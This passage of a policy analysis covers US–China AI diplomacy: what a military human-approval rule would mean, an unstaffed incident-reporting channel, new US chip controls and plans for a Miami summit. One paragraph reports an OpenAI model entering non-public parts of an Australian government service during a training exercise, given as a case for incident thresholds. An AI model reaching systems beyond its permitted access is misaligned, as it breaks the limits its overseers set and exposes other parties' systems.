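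Neither navy is likely to accept the last meaning for its own ships. Officials would probably choose one of the first two, neither of which would change existing defences.

They could also exempt the ship by deciding that shooting down incoming missiles isn't a "major" action. But suppose one of the six objects was a crewed patrol aircraft that the software had misread. The interceptor kills everyone aboard, and an action classed as minor causes a crisis between the two countries. A rule that humans must approve major actions is only useful if someone can tell beforehand which actions are major. Officials could settle this with a list, for example by requiring a person's approval before any system fires at something that may carry people or at the other country's territory.

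A strike on territory would show the limits of even a good definition. Suppose the software traces the missiles to a launcher on the coast and recommends destroying it. Any sensible definition would count that as a major action, so an officer has to approve it. With 40 seconds left and no other source of information, the officer approves. This gap, which the Lima sentence shares, would let both governments say they had kept to the understanding because a human was involved, even if the software had picked the wrong launcher.

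The understanding still has some value. If both armed forces adopted even the second meaning of "involved" and told each other so, an officer who saw an unexplained launch would have some reason to think a person on the other side could still stop it. But military officers would have to work out those definitions, and trade negotiators were running the only AI talks under way.

### The November round and the incident channel

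The September announcements set one deadline that outsiders could check, which was for officials to hold another exchange in November. The governments had still not announced a date when EconoTimes reported on 17 November. No session is publicly known to have taken place since, so it is unclear whether officials met the deadline or, if they did, who led the talks.

The exchange may have taken place in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. Bessent travelled there with Trump, and He Lifeng, who had led the Chinese team in New York, sat in on the meeting. The two could easily have talked about AI on the side, and either government could count that as the next round. That round would have little substance, because experts can't compare ways of testing models on the sidelines of a summit that also dealt with tariffs, Taiwan and a visit from Putin.

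The incident channel had made no more public progress. EconoTimes found that the public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents the governments should report, or what either should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Officials may have settled some of these points privately, but nobody has announced that the channel is open, so it is hard to count it as working.

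An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold is difficult to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed. Washington would have had nothing to report to Beijing if the two governments set the threshold by harm done, but the incident would surely qualify if they set it by what the model did, because the next system to get into a foreign government's computers during an exercise might get into China's.

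Officials also have to decide which government should send the alert. As Bessent described it on 10 November, either side should be able to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. That works if the government whose models are involved learns of the incident first. But if criminals download a Chinese open-weight model and use it against an American bank, Beijing may learn about the attack from Washington. Washington's alert would then sound like an accusation, particularly since Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview where he announced the military understanding.

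None of these jobs requires the two presidents to meet. Officials already had permission from the September summit to set up the channel, and Xi said in Shenzhen that the teams had to keep up. If the channel still has no staff or procedures in the spring, it will be hard to blame a lack of presidential authorization.

### A chip rule in the same week

The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips on 16 November. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they couldn't buy. The restrictions took effect on the 19th, the day of the presidents' summit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

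In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had turned a meeting about AI risk into one about chips, and there was no second round. This time Xi met Trump on schedule and asked for more coordination on AI. The Chinese readouts don't mention export controls, though Xi had complained about them at Woodside and in Lima. They contain only a general request that the two countries address each other's economic concerns. There was also a spying controversy that month around the American chip company Nvidia. China's Foreign Ministry called it a smear, and Bessent said the presidents had not discussed it.

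This is the strongest argument that agreement on AI risks can survive rivalry over the technology. Bessent made a version of it when he told CNBC that competition had "nothing to do with" whether a human should be involved in launching a major operation. In the same interview, he defended the chip restrictions and insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead. These positions are compatible, since the Soviet Union and the United States reached agreements on nuclear risk while building more weapons.

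One counterargument is that the understanding survived because neither side had to give anything up for it, so neither had a reason to break it off over chips. Human control of weapons was already Chinese policy, and the United States had made its own promise on nuclear decisions before Lima. As far as is publicly known, the Shenzhen understanding doesn't require either country to give up a weapon, change a procedure or show the other anything. Beijing hasn't had to publish it.

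The second case is stronger on the present evidence, but the chip rule is too recent to be a fair test. Beijing was hosting both APEC and the three-way summit that week, and a public quarrel over data centres would have spoiled the occasion. Its officials also had little time to learn what the rule would cost Chinese companies. If they object, they are more likely to do so at the next working-level meeting, where they can easily raise the rule because the same people negotiate on AI and trade. A postponed session, or one in which the Chinese side again spoke mostly about chips, would suggest that little had changed since Geneva. It would be real progress if the two sides compared testing methods while the rule stayed in force.

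### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent called the frequency of their meetings historic and said that the relationship between the two men now defined US–China relations (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Xi does not always attend the G20, so going to Miami would be a deliberate choice.

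The business to be settled there was mostly about trade. As of 20 November, the presidents still had to complete the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a truce that runs out in January. BigGo Finance reported that they had already agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but in Reuters' account of Bessent's interview, its future was still undecided. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

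Reuters did not list AI among the items for Miami, and Washington's opposition to new oversight bodies also makes a large agreement there unlikely. The presidents could still have both governments publish the same sentence about the role of humans in military decisions, as they did for nuclear weapons in Lima. This would take very little time and would at least make clear whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.
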